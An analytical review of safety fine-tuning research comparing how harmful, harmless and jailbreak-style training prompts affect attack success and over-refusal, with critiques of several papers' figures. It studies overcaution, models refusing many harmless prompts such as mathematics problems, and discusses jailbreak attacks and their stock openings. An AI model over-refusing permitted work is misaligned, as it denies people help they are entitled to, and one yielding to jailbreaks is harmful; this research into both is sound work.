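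If the explanation is right, the two WildJailbreak columns in the main table understate the safety benefit of the adversarial benign prompts. A team that looked only at the attack success rate (ASR) on familiar attacks would conclude that these harmless prompts make a model slightly less safe. But removing them more than doubled the ASR on attacks from other sources.

### Was it the mix or the amount?

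The paper doesn't give the sizes of the reduced safety sets, but they were probably smaller than the full one, which could explain some of the differences. If the team deleted the missing kinds without replacing them, safety examples fell from 40% of the training data to 25% with the harmful-only set and about 14% with the plain harmful set.

WildJailbreak doesn't contain enough prompts of the remaining kinds to bring a reduced set back up to 200,000, so each reduced set must have either been smaller than that or repeated some examples.

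The runs with half the general data provide a partial check. The team combined 150,000 general examples with safety sets of 2,000 to 60,000 examples. At each size, they compared a set with all four kinds of prompt, a set with only the two plain kinds and a set with only the two adversarial kinds. At 60,000 examples, *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a WildJailbreak ASR of 57.0% for the plain set and 2.3% for the full mix. HarmBench ASR was 15.7% for the adversarial set and 2.5% for the full mix. These gaps are close to those in the main experiment, so they come from the composition of the safety data, not the amount.

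Adding more plain or adversarial data does little to make up for leaving out the other. Increasing the plain set from 2,000 examples to 60,000 reduced WildJailbreak ASR only from 64.0% to 57.0%. The same increase in adversarial data cut HarmBench ASR from 32.1% to 15.7%, but 2,000 examples of all four kinds brought it to 6.9%.

The same runs show how plain and adversarial prompts act together. A mixed set of 4,000 contains 2,000 of each, so its results can be compared with those from training on each half alone.

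| Plain + adversarial prompts | HarmBench ASR, mixed | HarmBench ASR, plain half alone | WildJailbreak ASR, mixed | WildJailbreak ASR, adversarial half alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 + 2,000 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 11.1% | 10.8% |
| 10,000 + 10,000 | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
| 20,000 + 20,000 | 4.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 + 30,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 4.3% |

On each test, the mixed set does about as well as the relevant half alone. The halves don't interfere with each other or help each other much, except perhaps at the largest size. As the authors say, combining the two forms gives the most robust protection, but this is mainly because a model that faces both direct and disguised requests needs both kinds of training.

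Training set size is unlikely to explain why refusals of adversarial benign prompts rose to about 54%, though this can't be checked in the same direct way because no equal-sized run used harmful prompts alone. If the team sampled 50,000 prompts for each, the plain harmful and adversarial harmful sets were the same size, yet training on them produced refusal rates of 2.0% and 54.8%. A set with only about 1,000 adversarial harmful prompts and 1,000 adversarial benign ones produced a refusal rate of 7.6%.

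The runs also help rule out training set size as the reason harmless prompts made the models safer. A model trained on about 5,000 adversarial harmful and 5,000 adversarial benign prompts had a DAN ASR of 26.3%. The main experiment's adversarial harmful model had an ASR of 44.3%, even though it was probably trained on ten times as many harmful prompts.

### Familiar attacks, an old model and single runs

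The WildJailbreak test attacks resemble the training data because the team made both by the same method, from the same pool of tactics. The underlying harmful requests in the test don't overlap with those in training, and the team replaced some stock openings with synonyms, such as "Picture yourself as" for "Imagine you are". But the test still mostly measures resistance to a familiar style of attack. The full-mix model's ASR was 1.7% on these attacks and 14.0% on the DAN prompts, so the lower number is a poor predictor of how the model would handle jailbreaks from other sources.

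The adversarial benign test has the same weakness. The team made its prompts with the same method as the training prompts, so the full mix's 1.6% refusal rate may be too low an estimate for harmless prompts that resemble other styles of jailbreak. The comparison with 54.4% is still valid because both models were tested on the same prompts.

The 2,000 attacks also provide less information than 2,000 independent prompts would. They are variations on the roughly 200 standard HarmBench behaviours, and a model that answers one version of a request is more likely to answer another. A confidence interval that treated the attacks as independent would be too narrow. The gap between 57.5% and 1.7% would still be statistically significant after any reasonable correction, but a difference like 2.5% against 1.7% might not be.

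Each row of the main table comes from a single training run. Training again with a different random order would change the results somewhat, and the confidence intervals above don't include that variation. The runs with different amounts of safety data give a rough idea of how large it is. With all four kinds of prompt and the full general data, DAN ASR was 19.7% at 80,000 safety examples, 25.0% at 120,000 and 14.0% at 160,000. More safety data probably didn't make the model worse and then much better, so differences of five or even ten points on that test could be noise. XSTest refusals varied less, from 17 to 22 out of 250 across 14 runs with all four kinds, but that range is still wider than the three-prompt gap between the full mix and the harmful-only model.

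The appendix swaps the headings of the two XSTest columns, so its tables appear to show the full-mix model refusing 86.5% of safe prompts and 8.8% of unsafe ones. The F1 scores match only the labels in the main table.

The effect of the model's age is harder to assess. The team also trained a 13-billion-parameter version on the full mix, with similar results (2.5% ASR on HarmBench, 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 2.4% refusal of adversarial benign prompts), but didn't repeat any of the reduced mixes at that size. A stronger base model might need fewer contrast prompts to separate a harmful request from its framing, or might already refuse many direct requests before safety training. Either would change how much each kind of prompt adds. The ablation is therefore better evidence about which mistakes a model can make when one kind is left out than about how often a current model would make them.

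## Why do ordinary harmless examples fail to prevent over-refusal?

All the models in that ablation trained on 300,000 ordinary examples with helpful answers, yet one still refused 54.8% of the adversarial benign prompts. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute over-refusal to the harmless wording in harmful prompts, which training ties to refusal along with the harmful part. In their opening example, a user wants help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training example also pairs "create a video" and "Can you help me" with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such wording a refusal trigger.

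### How harmless wording becomes a trigger

The training objective adds up two losses:

L = α · Σ ℓ(x_h, y_r) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(x_b, y_a)

Here x_h is a harmful prompt with its refusal y_r, and x_b is a harmless prompt with its helpful answer y_a. In supervised fine-tuning, ℓ falls as the model gives the target response a higher probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count, and at α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone. Only the harmless examples can teach the model to tell the harmful words in a prompt from the harmless ones.

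To find the triggers, the team had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to keep those events but remove the harm. If GPT-4o refused to answer the rewritten prompt, they tried again. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each less similar to the original. The table shows the rewrites of one harmful prompt, which asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet in an office and steal sensitive documents, along with refusal rates over the whole set of rewritten prompts. The model is an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which refuses very little before safety training.

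| Version | Filing-cabinet example | Before safety training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless data (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | How to access an office filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | The same request in other words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | The same request without "legally" | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | How to obtain documents safely from an office | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

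The 100% refusal rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything, and this test included no unrelated prompts to check. The α = 0.2 column is more informative, because refusals there fall as the wording moves away from the harmful original. The paper doesn't name the harmless data used in that run. It was probably Alpaca, the general instruction dataset, since a model trained to answer the triggers would be unlikely to refuse 71% of them.

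The team also examined the internal representations of a Llama 2 model trained on refusals alone. They measured the cosine similarity between each prompt from Koala, a set of general user requests, and its 5 to 20 nearest triggers, using the representation at the last token and averaging over layer 15 and above. The Koala prompts that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This evidence is partly circular because the model also refuses nearly all the triggers, so the similarity may only reflect that it is about to refuse in both cases.

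Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, have better evidence on this point, because the similarity they measured was already there before safety training. Their measure K compares the changes to the model's parameters that two prompts call for. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

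On 25 prompts of each kind, K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high and stayed roughly constant throughout safety training. So as the model learned to refuse harmful prompts, it also kept becoming more likely to refuse the look-alikes.

### What ordinary data can and can't correct

Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and the models refused over 20% of harmless look-alikes. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt, such as a request to describe how a hurricane forms, rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

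A simple count suggests why ordinary data helps with some wording and not with other wording. Suppose a phrase appears in h harmful training prompts and b harmless ones. A model that relied on this phrase alone would refuse with probability:

h / (h + b)

If "can you help me" appears in 50 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, about 9% of the prompts containing it are harmful, and adding more ordinary harmless data lowers that share. If "filing cabinet" appears in one harmful prompt and no harmless ones, the share is 100%, and it stays there even after adding 20,000 harmless examples that never mention filing cabinets. These counts are invented, and real models combine many cues, but the same pattern should hold.

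This would explain the odd pattern in the WildJailbreak ablation. Ordinary data contains many plain questions, so training only on harmful prompts barely increased refusals on XSTest. But ordinary data contains few elaborate scenarios that tell the model to forget its rules, so nothing offset the link between that style and refusal.

### An older remedy

Researchers met the same problem in simpler language tasks and addressed it by editing examples. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, studied classifiers that decide whether a film review is positive or negative. These classifiers pick up on irrelevant cues, such as the film's genre. The team paid crowdworkers to reverse the verdict of each review while changing as little else as possible. A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified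 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of the edited ones. When it trained on both versions, it classified 81.7% of the original test reviews and 92.0% of the edited ones correctly. Each genre now appeared equally often with positive and negative verdicts, so genre no longer predicted the verdict.

The term "contrast set" comes from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). They had experts edit test examples slightly, usually in ways that changed the correct answer, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited versions. Their contrast sets are narrower than the contrast prompts in a safety set, which need only resemble harmful prompts. They are closer to boundary pairs, such as the filing-cabinet theft and its lawful version.

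Gardner and colleagues meant contrast sets for testing and kept them out of training because a model could learn new shortcuts from the edits. The same concern applies to refusal triggers. GPT-4o added "legally and securely" to the filing-cabinet prompt, and a model trained on enough prompts like this might learn to answer anything containing the word "legally". Xue and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

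### 248 matched prompts against 22,000 ordinary ones

Xue and colleagues used their triggers to build 248 harmless training prompts with helpful answers, roughly one for each harmful prompt. They compared this matched set with about 22,000 Alpaca examples, keeping the harmful prompts and refusals the same in both cases. The table shows results for uncensored versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B after supervised fine-tuning.

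| Test | Llama 3: before | Llama 3: Alpaca | Llama 3: matched | Qwen2.5: before | Qwen2.5: Alpaca | Qwen2.5: matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless prompts refused** | | | | | | |
| Koala (general requests) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 3.3% | 43.3% | 15.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 30.4% | 0% |
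| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 0% | 74.1% | 0.8% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.8% | 59.2% | 10.4% | 99.5% | 51.6% |
| **ASR** | | | | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 90.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 78.0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.5% | 0% | 2.1% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 3.6% |

The matched set reduced refusals in all ten comparisons and raised the attack success rate (ASR) in all six comparisons of ASR. Training effects that spread between similar prompts could explain the ASR increase, because learning to answer harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones should make the model a little more willing to answer the harmful ones.

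The matched set helped the models tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, rather than just making them refuse less across the board. The Alpaca-trained Llama 3 refused 98.6% of SORRY-Bench's harmful prompts and 99.8% of OR-Bench's hard but harmless ones, so it wasn't distinguishing between them. With the matched set, it refused 92.0% of the harmful prompts and 59.2% of the harmless ones, which is a real improvement, though the model still over-refuses badly.

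In nine of the ten comparisons above, refusals are higher with Xue and colleagues' method than at baseline, meaning the model before safety training. In the tenth, Qwen2.5 on mathematics, they are equal. The paper's own figures therefore don't support its claim that the method brings refusals below the baseline.

The Alpaca results are also strange because the Alpaca-trained Llama 3 refused 95.8% of school mathematics problems, which share little wording with requests for help with crimes. If this is the same model as in the α = 0.2 column earlier, it refused mathematics more often than it refused the triggers. The authors suggest that words like "inject" and "drop" make database queries look risky, but that can't explain why it refused mathematics. Something else probably went wrong in this run, which would make the matched set look better than it should.

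Two further experiments are more convincing. In one, the team trained Llama 2 on refusals that follow a short compliant opening. This time the Alpaca version refused triggers most often, at 66.9% (again assuming that the α = 0.2 run used Alpaca), compared with 51.2% of mathematics problems, 33.3% of Koala prompts and 10.2% of database queries.

In the other, they trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward for safe responses. The Alpaca version answered every mathematics problem and 97.9% of the database queries, so it wasn't refusing everything. It still refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, compared with 57.1% for the matched version. This is the best evidence in the paper that ordinary data leaves over-refusal that matched data partly removes. But matched data also reduced safety more this time, with ASR on SORRY-Bench rising from 8.2% to 25.3%.

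To test whether the prompts have to be close matches, the team retrained Llama 3 with the looser Level 2 or Level 3 versions instead. Koala refusals rose from 21.1% to 54.6% with Level 2 and 60.3% with Level 3, about as bad as with Alpaca, while ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%, respectively. Level 2 drops only one detail from each prompt, so it is surprising that nearly all the benefit disappeared. The result suggests that closeness matters, but I'd want to see it repeated before relying on the size of the effect.

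### What α does when the sets differ in size

As Xue and colleagues write their loss, each part is a sum, so a larger set counts for more. Take α = 0.2 and 256 harmful prompts, the number in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, whose setup they follow. Alongside 22,000 Alpaca examples, the refusals would have only 0.3% of the total weight:

(0.2 × 256) / (0.2 × 256 + 0.8 × 22,000) ≈ 0.003

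Alongside 248 matched prompts, they would have about 21%. The Alpaca models should then have refused much less than the matched models, but they refused much more.

The team probably used averages instead of sums. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) writes the same loss with averages and implements α = 0.2 by putting 16 harmful and 64 harmless examples in each batch. The refusals then get a fifth of the weight regardless of the harmless set's size, which makes the comparison fairer.

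It also affects how to interpret the comparison of 248 prompts with 22,000. That earlier paper makes ten passes through its 256 harmful examples, which takes 160 batches and 10,240 harmless examples. On the same schedule, a model would see less than half of the Alpaca set, but each matched prompt about 41 times. The matched set would require fewer written prompts, but the model would train on harmless examples just as much.

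A few look-alikes in a large general mix seem to have much less effect than a harmless set made up entirely of them. Lu and colleagues added XSTest's 250 safe prompts to their mix, where they made up about 1% of the data. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance on OR-Bench rose from 34% to 53%, but Llama 3 8B's stayed at 59%. Even on the XSTest prompts, which the models had now trained on, compliance rose only from 66% to 74% for Qwen and from 79% to 84% for Llama.

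### Counting refusals by keyword

Xue and colleagues score every response by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". They count a response to a harmless prompt as a refusal if it contains such a phrase, and they count a response to a harmful prompt as a successful attack if it doesn't, even if the response is harmless or nonsense.

For over-refusal, this seems good enough. Cui and colleagues compared keyword matching with GPT-4 on responses from two models, and the results differed by only 2.4% and 1.2%. For harmful answers, it does much worse:

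- *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports that a keyword judge agreed with human labels 56% of the time, compared with over 90% for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.
- In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), keyword matching had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 with human labels, while large language models fine-tuned as judges scored 0.81 to 0.84.
- *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gives a false positive rate of 53.2% for a keyword judge and 4.8% for GPT-4.

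Much of this testing used jailbreaks, which tend to draw stranger responses than direct requests do, so the judge's errors may be smaller here. The errors may also make the matched set look worse than it is. A model trained on lawful versions of harmful prompts might respond to a request about burglary with advice on calling a locksmith, and the keyword judge would count that as a successful attack. Some of the rise from 1.4% to 8.0% could therefore come from harmless responses, but it is impossible to tell how much without a better judge.

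### Repetitive refusals

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, attribute over-refusal to the training responses rather than the prompts. The refusals are worded alike even though the harmful prompts vary a lot. In a sample of WildJailbreak responses, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in ordinary instruction data. The researchers argue that a model memorises the stock refusal and then produces it too readily.

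They looked for signs of this in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. They compared 1-billion-parameter models trained with different shares of safety data, using principal component analysis to find the directions in which these vectors vary most. As the share rose from 0% to 40%, a main direction moved away from the corresponding direction in the model trained without safety data (cosine similarity fell from 1.0 to 0.85), and false refusals on XSTest rose from 63% to 84%.

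But 63% is a very high starting point for a model with no safety examples. The WildJailbreak team's model without safety data refused 8.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. Most of the false refusals in Liu and colleagues' models must have come from something other than the share of safety data, perhaps refusals hidden in the general data. The internal changes only correlate with the refusals. The abstract describes the proposed fix as an extra loss that penalises concentrating variance in a few directions, but the formula has a minus sign that rewards it. Liu and colleagues report that the fix works, but this mismatch makes it hard to say what that implies about the cause.

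Kim and Kim provide stronger evidence that repetition matters. When they added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every training response that only explains, compliance with XSTest's safe prompts fell from 71% to 44%, even though the phrase is not a refusal. Replacing the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones raised compliance from 39% to 55%.

In another experiment, they linked repetition to refusal triggers. They chose five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five models on the same 256 harmful prompts. Each model was assigned a different word and saw the stock refusal only on the roughly 51 prompts containing it, with explanations alone on the rest. They then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts per word. For each word, the model that had seen stock refusals on that word complied least often, on average about 11 percentage points below the other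 four. The individual gaps are noisy with only 50 prompts per word, but all five are in the same direction.

In both accounts, models learn to associate refusal with surface features of the prompt, and Kim and Kim's result suggests that a fixed refusal phrase strengthens this association. Varying the refusals weakens it, as does adding matched harmless prompts. Using both might well help more than either alone, but neither team tried them together.

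## Must the mix include harmless prompts written like jailbreaks?

In the WildJailbreak ablation, which started from a model with no safety training, adding adversarial benign prompts to adversarial harmful ones cut refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts from 54.8% to 2.8%. Most people who fine-tune an open model start from one that already refuses many requests, and adding adversarial benign prompts seems to help less with those models. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two such models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on jailbreaks with and without an equal number of adversarial benign prompts.

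Their result also bears on a prediction in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. That paper's team trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks with no harmless prompts in the mix, and the model answered far fewer harmless look-alikes afterwards. The team expected "appropriate data mixing" to fix this.

### Scoring a prompt by 64 answers

Gupta and colleagues took 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the target model answer each one 64 times, sampling at random so that the answers varied. Three safety classifiers judged every answer, and the majority decided. A prompt's difficulty is its harmful rate:

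hr(p) = (answers judged harmful) / 64

The team kept only prompts that drew harmful answers some of the time but not always, because training needed both a harmful answer to correct and a safe one to train on. For the 8B model, this removed 2,607 prompts that never drew a harmful answer and 5 that always did, leaving 2,388. For the 3B model, it removed 2,504 and 8 respectively, leaving 2,488.

Most of the remaining prompts are easy. On the 8B model, 31% of them drew a harmful answer less than 5% of the time, and only 10% did so at least 60% of the time. Some of the easiest may remain only because of judge errors. If the majority vote wrongly flagged one safe answer in a hundred, a prompt with 64 safe answers would have a 47% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁶⁴).

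The training target for each harmful prompt is one of the model's own safe answers, picked at random. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* gives two reasons to prefer a model's own answers: older responses may follow an outdated policy, and they may come from a weaker model. Lee and colleagues add a mathematical one. Suppose a model's answer to some prompt passes the safety filter with probability a. Of all the ways to give only passing answers, the one closest to the model's present behaviour is to keep its own passing answers in their present proportions. The distance it has to move, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), is then:

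KL = −ln a

When the model already handles a prompt well, its probability of giving a good response is near 1 and the log loss is close to 0. When it fails half the time, the loss is 0.69. The prompts in a safety set can therefore differ a lot in how much they change the model, even when each counts as one example.

The harmless half came from 3,000 adversarial benign prompts. The model answered each prompt four times, and the team kept the prompts that got at least one answer that wasn't a refusal, using that answer as the training target.

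### Five training sets

| Set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The hardest half of the pool | None |
| Random | A random half of the pool | None |
| Control | None | Plain benign, as many as the set it is compared with |
| Hard-Mixed | Same as Hard | Adversarial benign, 1:1 |
| Random-Mixed | Same as Random | Adversarial benign, 1:1 |

Half the pool is 1,194 prompts for the 8B model and 1,244 for the 3B. Hard-Mixed contains the same harmful prompts as Hard, in the same order and with the same target answers, but alternates them with harmless prompts. This isolates the effect of adding the harmless half much better than the WildJailbreak ablation could. But the mixed models train for twice as many steps, so the team also tested a longer Control run.

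All the runs used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. Each made a single pass over the training data with one random seed.

In the table below, WJ is the WildJailbreak test and WGM is WildGuardMix, a related dataset with its own adversarial prompts. "Untouched" is the released model before this training, and "Control" is the shorter run.

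| Model | ASR, WJ | ASR, WGM | Adversarial benign refused, WJ | Adversarial benign refused, WGM | Plain benign refused, WGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B** | | | | | |
| Untouched | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 0.3% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 2.9% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
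| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 4.4% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |
| **3B** | | | | | |
| Untouched | 20.1% | 6.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 5.1% |
| Control | 11.8% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 28.1% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.1% | 55.1% |
| Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 3.4% | 1.8% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 6.8% | 3.8% | 52.4% | 54.5% | 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone nearly eliminates harmful answers, but the models also refuse most harmless prompts written in that style and a third to a half of the plain harmless ones. Adding adversarial benign prompts reverses much of this over-refusal. On the 8B model, mixing cuts Hard's refusals of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts from 83.8% to 49.0%, while the attack success rate rises from 2.1% to 5.1%. The test is small, but the 95% interval for the drop in refusals is roughly 26 to 43 points.

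Training on the mix also more than halved refusals of plain benign prompts, although it contained no such prompts. So at least some of what a model learns from answering harmless jailbreak-style prompts carries over to ordinary ones.

The Control results are stranger than the paper suggests. Control trains the model on its own unfiltered answers to harmless prompts, so a is 1, −ln a is 0, and in principle the model should barely change. But the 8B model's refusals of adversarial benign prompts rose by 8 to 10 points, and the 3B model's ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 20.1% to 11.8%, even though training included no harmful prompts. On ClearHarm, a test of clearly harmful requests, the 8B model's ASR rose from 1.1% to 6.8%. As Gupta and colleagues point out, these shifts are far too small to explain the jump to 84%. But they suggest that a single run can drift by several points for reasons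 unrelated to the mix, and some of the comparisons below involve gaps of only three points.

### Is it better to train on the hardest prompts?

Among the mixed models, training on the hardest half gives a lower ASR on WildJailbreak than training on a random half (5.1% against 7.9% on the 8B model, and 3.4% against 6.8% on the 3B). But it also raises over-refusal by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B, compared with the random half. Without mixing, the two halves don't differ consistently, perhaps because both already push ASR close to zero.

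Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on the hardest prompts makes a model refuse aggressively, while training on a broader selection helps it make finer distinctions. A simpler possibility is that one half of the mix affects the model more strongly than the other.

The 8B model refused in 17.5% of its sampled answers to adversarial benign prompts. For 9% of the prompts, none of the four tries gave a usable answer. If refusals had fallen at random, almost every prompt would have had at least one, so the model was repeatedly refusing the same prompts, and the filter removed them. On the remaining 91%, the model refused only about 9% of the time. The harmless half therefore consists mostly of prompts the model already answers and leaves out the ones it most needs to learn to answer.

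The harmful half is quite different. Estimating from the paper's distribution of harmful rates, the 8B model failed on the average prompt in the hardest half about 38% of the time, and on the average prompt in the whole pool about 21% of the time. Here is the size of the change that each kind asks for, at those average rates:

| Prompts | Unwanted answers before training | −ln a |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial benign | 9% | 0.10 |
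| Harmful, random half | 21% | 0.24 |
| Harmful, hardest half | 38% | 0.48 |

By this rough measure, a "1:1" mix pushes the model towards refusing about five times as hard as towards answering in Hard-Mixed, and between two and three times as hard in Random-Mixed. That would give Hard-Mixed lower ASR and higher over-refusal than Random-Mixed, which matches the results. These ratios apply only to the start of training, though. As the model starts to refuse harmless prompts, the compliant target answers become less likely, so training on them pushes harder towards answering.

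If this is right, the obvious improvement is to select harmless prompts by difficulty too, choosing the ones the model most often refuses by mistake. The study didn't include a test of this.

Other teams have drawn different lessons about difficulty. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, prefer moderately difficult prompts. They discard the easy ones and then sample each remaining prompt, of difficulty d, with a weight that peaks at a target d\* suited to the model's size:

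weight ∝ exp(−(d − d\*)² / 2s²)

Here s sets how sharply the weight falls off. They train by reinforcement learning, which compares a model's answers to the same prompt, so the model learns little from a prompt on which every answer fails. Preference training may have a similar limit. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) found that training on the hardest quarter of a general prompt set gave worse results than training on an equal number of easier prompts, though it measured helpfulness rather than safety.

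Prompts that a model always gets wrong are still usable if the answer comes from another source. *DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a safety classifier rather than a chatbot, runs each example three times and writes corrected reasoning for those that fail every time. Gupta and colleagues propose something similar for jailbreaks that always succeed, but they had only 5 and 8 such prompts in 5,000, so it would hardly have changed their results.

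### Is mixing "strictly better"?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that their mixed models offer "strictly better" trade-offs than any model trained on jailbreaks alone, on both adversarial benign tests. In the usual sense of the phrase, one operating point is strictly better than another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. The table shows no such case, since every mixed model has a higher ASR than its unmixed counterpart. (On ClearHarm the claim mostly holds, because nearly all of these models have an ASR of about zero.)

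Whether mixing is worth it depends on how much worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. Suppose one percentage point of ASR costs w times as much as one point of over-refusal:

cost = w · ASR + over-refusal

In the 8B model's WildJailbreak results, going from the untouched model to Random-Mixed lowers ASR by 3.6 points and raises over-refusal by 7.6. The change is worthwhile if w is above 7.6 / 3.6, or about 2.1. The same calculation gives the other boundaries.

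| w | Lowest-cost 8B model, WildJailbreak tests |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Untouched |
| 2.1 to 6.8 | Random-Mixed |
| 6.8 to 11.6 | Hard-Mixed |
| Above 11.6 | Hard |

So mixing is the best choice for someone who cares moderately about jailbreaks. For someone who cares little about them, it is better to leave the model as it is, and for someone who cares a great deal, it is better to train on jailbreaks only. Random without mixing is never the best choice.

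On WildGuardMix, neither mixed model ever has the lowest cost. The untouched 8B model does until w reaches about 21, and Hard does after that. Random-Mixed has a higher ASR than the untouched model (4.4% against 3.2%) and more over-refusal (39.8% against 20.2%). The paper's statement that ASR stays well below the untouched model's on all three safety tests is therefore wrong for this one. These results don't support "strictly better", though the ASRs are small and another run might reverse their order.

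The 3B results depend on whether Control is included in the comparison. Without it, the WildJailbreak boundaries are similar to the 8B ones. Random-Mixed becomes best at a w of 2.9, Hard-Mixed at 4.1 and Random at 10.1. With Control included, its unexplained drop in ASR makes it better than either mixed model until w reaches 5.8.

A realistic w depends on traffic as well as harm. If, to use invented figures, a harmful answer is 50 times as bad as a needless refusal, and users send five adversarial benign prompts for every real jailbreak attempt, then w is 50 / 5 = 10, which favours Hard-Mixed. So w can be fairly low even for a developer who takes harmful answers seriously.

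The calculation also leaves out plain harmless prompts, which are far more common than either adversarial kind. We can include them by assuming ten for each adversarial benign prompt, treating a refusal of either kind as equally bad, and using the WildGuardMix refusal rates for the plain prompts. The untouched 8B model is then best until w reaches about 19, Hard-Mixed is best from there to about 71, and Random-Mixed is never best. Because plain questions are so common, tripling their refusal rate from 4.5% to 14.3% does a lot of harm, even though the percentage looks modest beside the others.

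### Why did equal mixing work better for WildJailbreak?

Comparing final refusal rates is slightly unfair to the newer study, because its models refused many adversarial benign prompts before any training. A better measure is how much of the *added* over-refusal the harmless prompts removed.

| Run | Before safety training | Harmful prompts only | With adversarial benign | Share of the increase removed |
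|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, Llama 2 7B | 0.8% | 54.8% | 2.8% | 96% |
| 8B, random half | 22.4% | 78.6% | 30.0% | 86% |
| 8B, hardest half | 22.4% | 83.8% | 49.0% | 57% |
| 3B, random half | 14.3% | 91.4% | 52.4% | 51% |
| 3B, hardest half | 14.3% | 90.0% | 66.2% | 31% |

The WildJailbreak team didn't select prompts by difficulty, so the random halves are the closer match. On the 8B model, how the prompts were selected accounts for much of the gap by itself, and Random-Mixed's 30.0% is about the same as the longer Control run's 30.5%. But the 3B model recovered only half of its lost compliance, and the 8B model recovered only 64% on WildGuardMix's adversarial benign prompts, so something else must also differ. There are at least four candidates.

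| | WildJailbreak ablation | Self-mined study, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base, no safety training | Instruct, already safety-trained |
| Adversarial prompts | Probably 50,000 of each kind, two passes | 1,194 of each kind, one pass |
| General data | 300,000 examples | None |
| Responses | GPT-3.5 | The model's own |

An instruct model already tends to refuse, and a little more training might easily strengthen that tendency. Researchers often start from base models to avoid this complication. *FalseReject* (2025) does so because built-in safety training would confound its results, and Kim and Kim do so because developers don't disclose how they trained their released models. Kim and Kim also found that one of those models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of harmful requests, so the "instruct" label is a poor guide to how much a model refuses. The initial refusal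 rate can't be the whole explanation, since the 3B model started with a lower rate than the 8B model and finished with a higher one.

Having few adversarial prompts doesn't cause the problem by itself, since *WildTeaming at Scale* reports a 7.6% refusal rate with about 1,000 of each kind. But that run also included 150,000 general examples and made two passes over the data, so it took thousands of training steps, while the 8B mixed models had taken about 240. Lu and colleagues found that over-refusal appears early in fine-tuning, so Gupta and colleagues may have measured their models before the harmless prompts had finished correcting it. They saved a checkpoint every 50 prompts but report only the one at half the pool.

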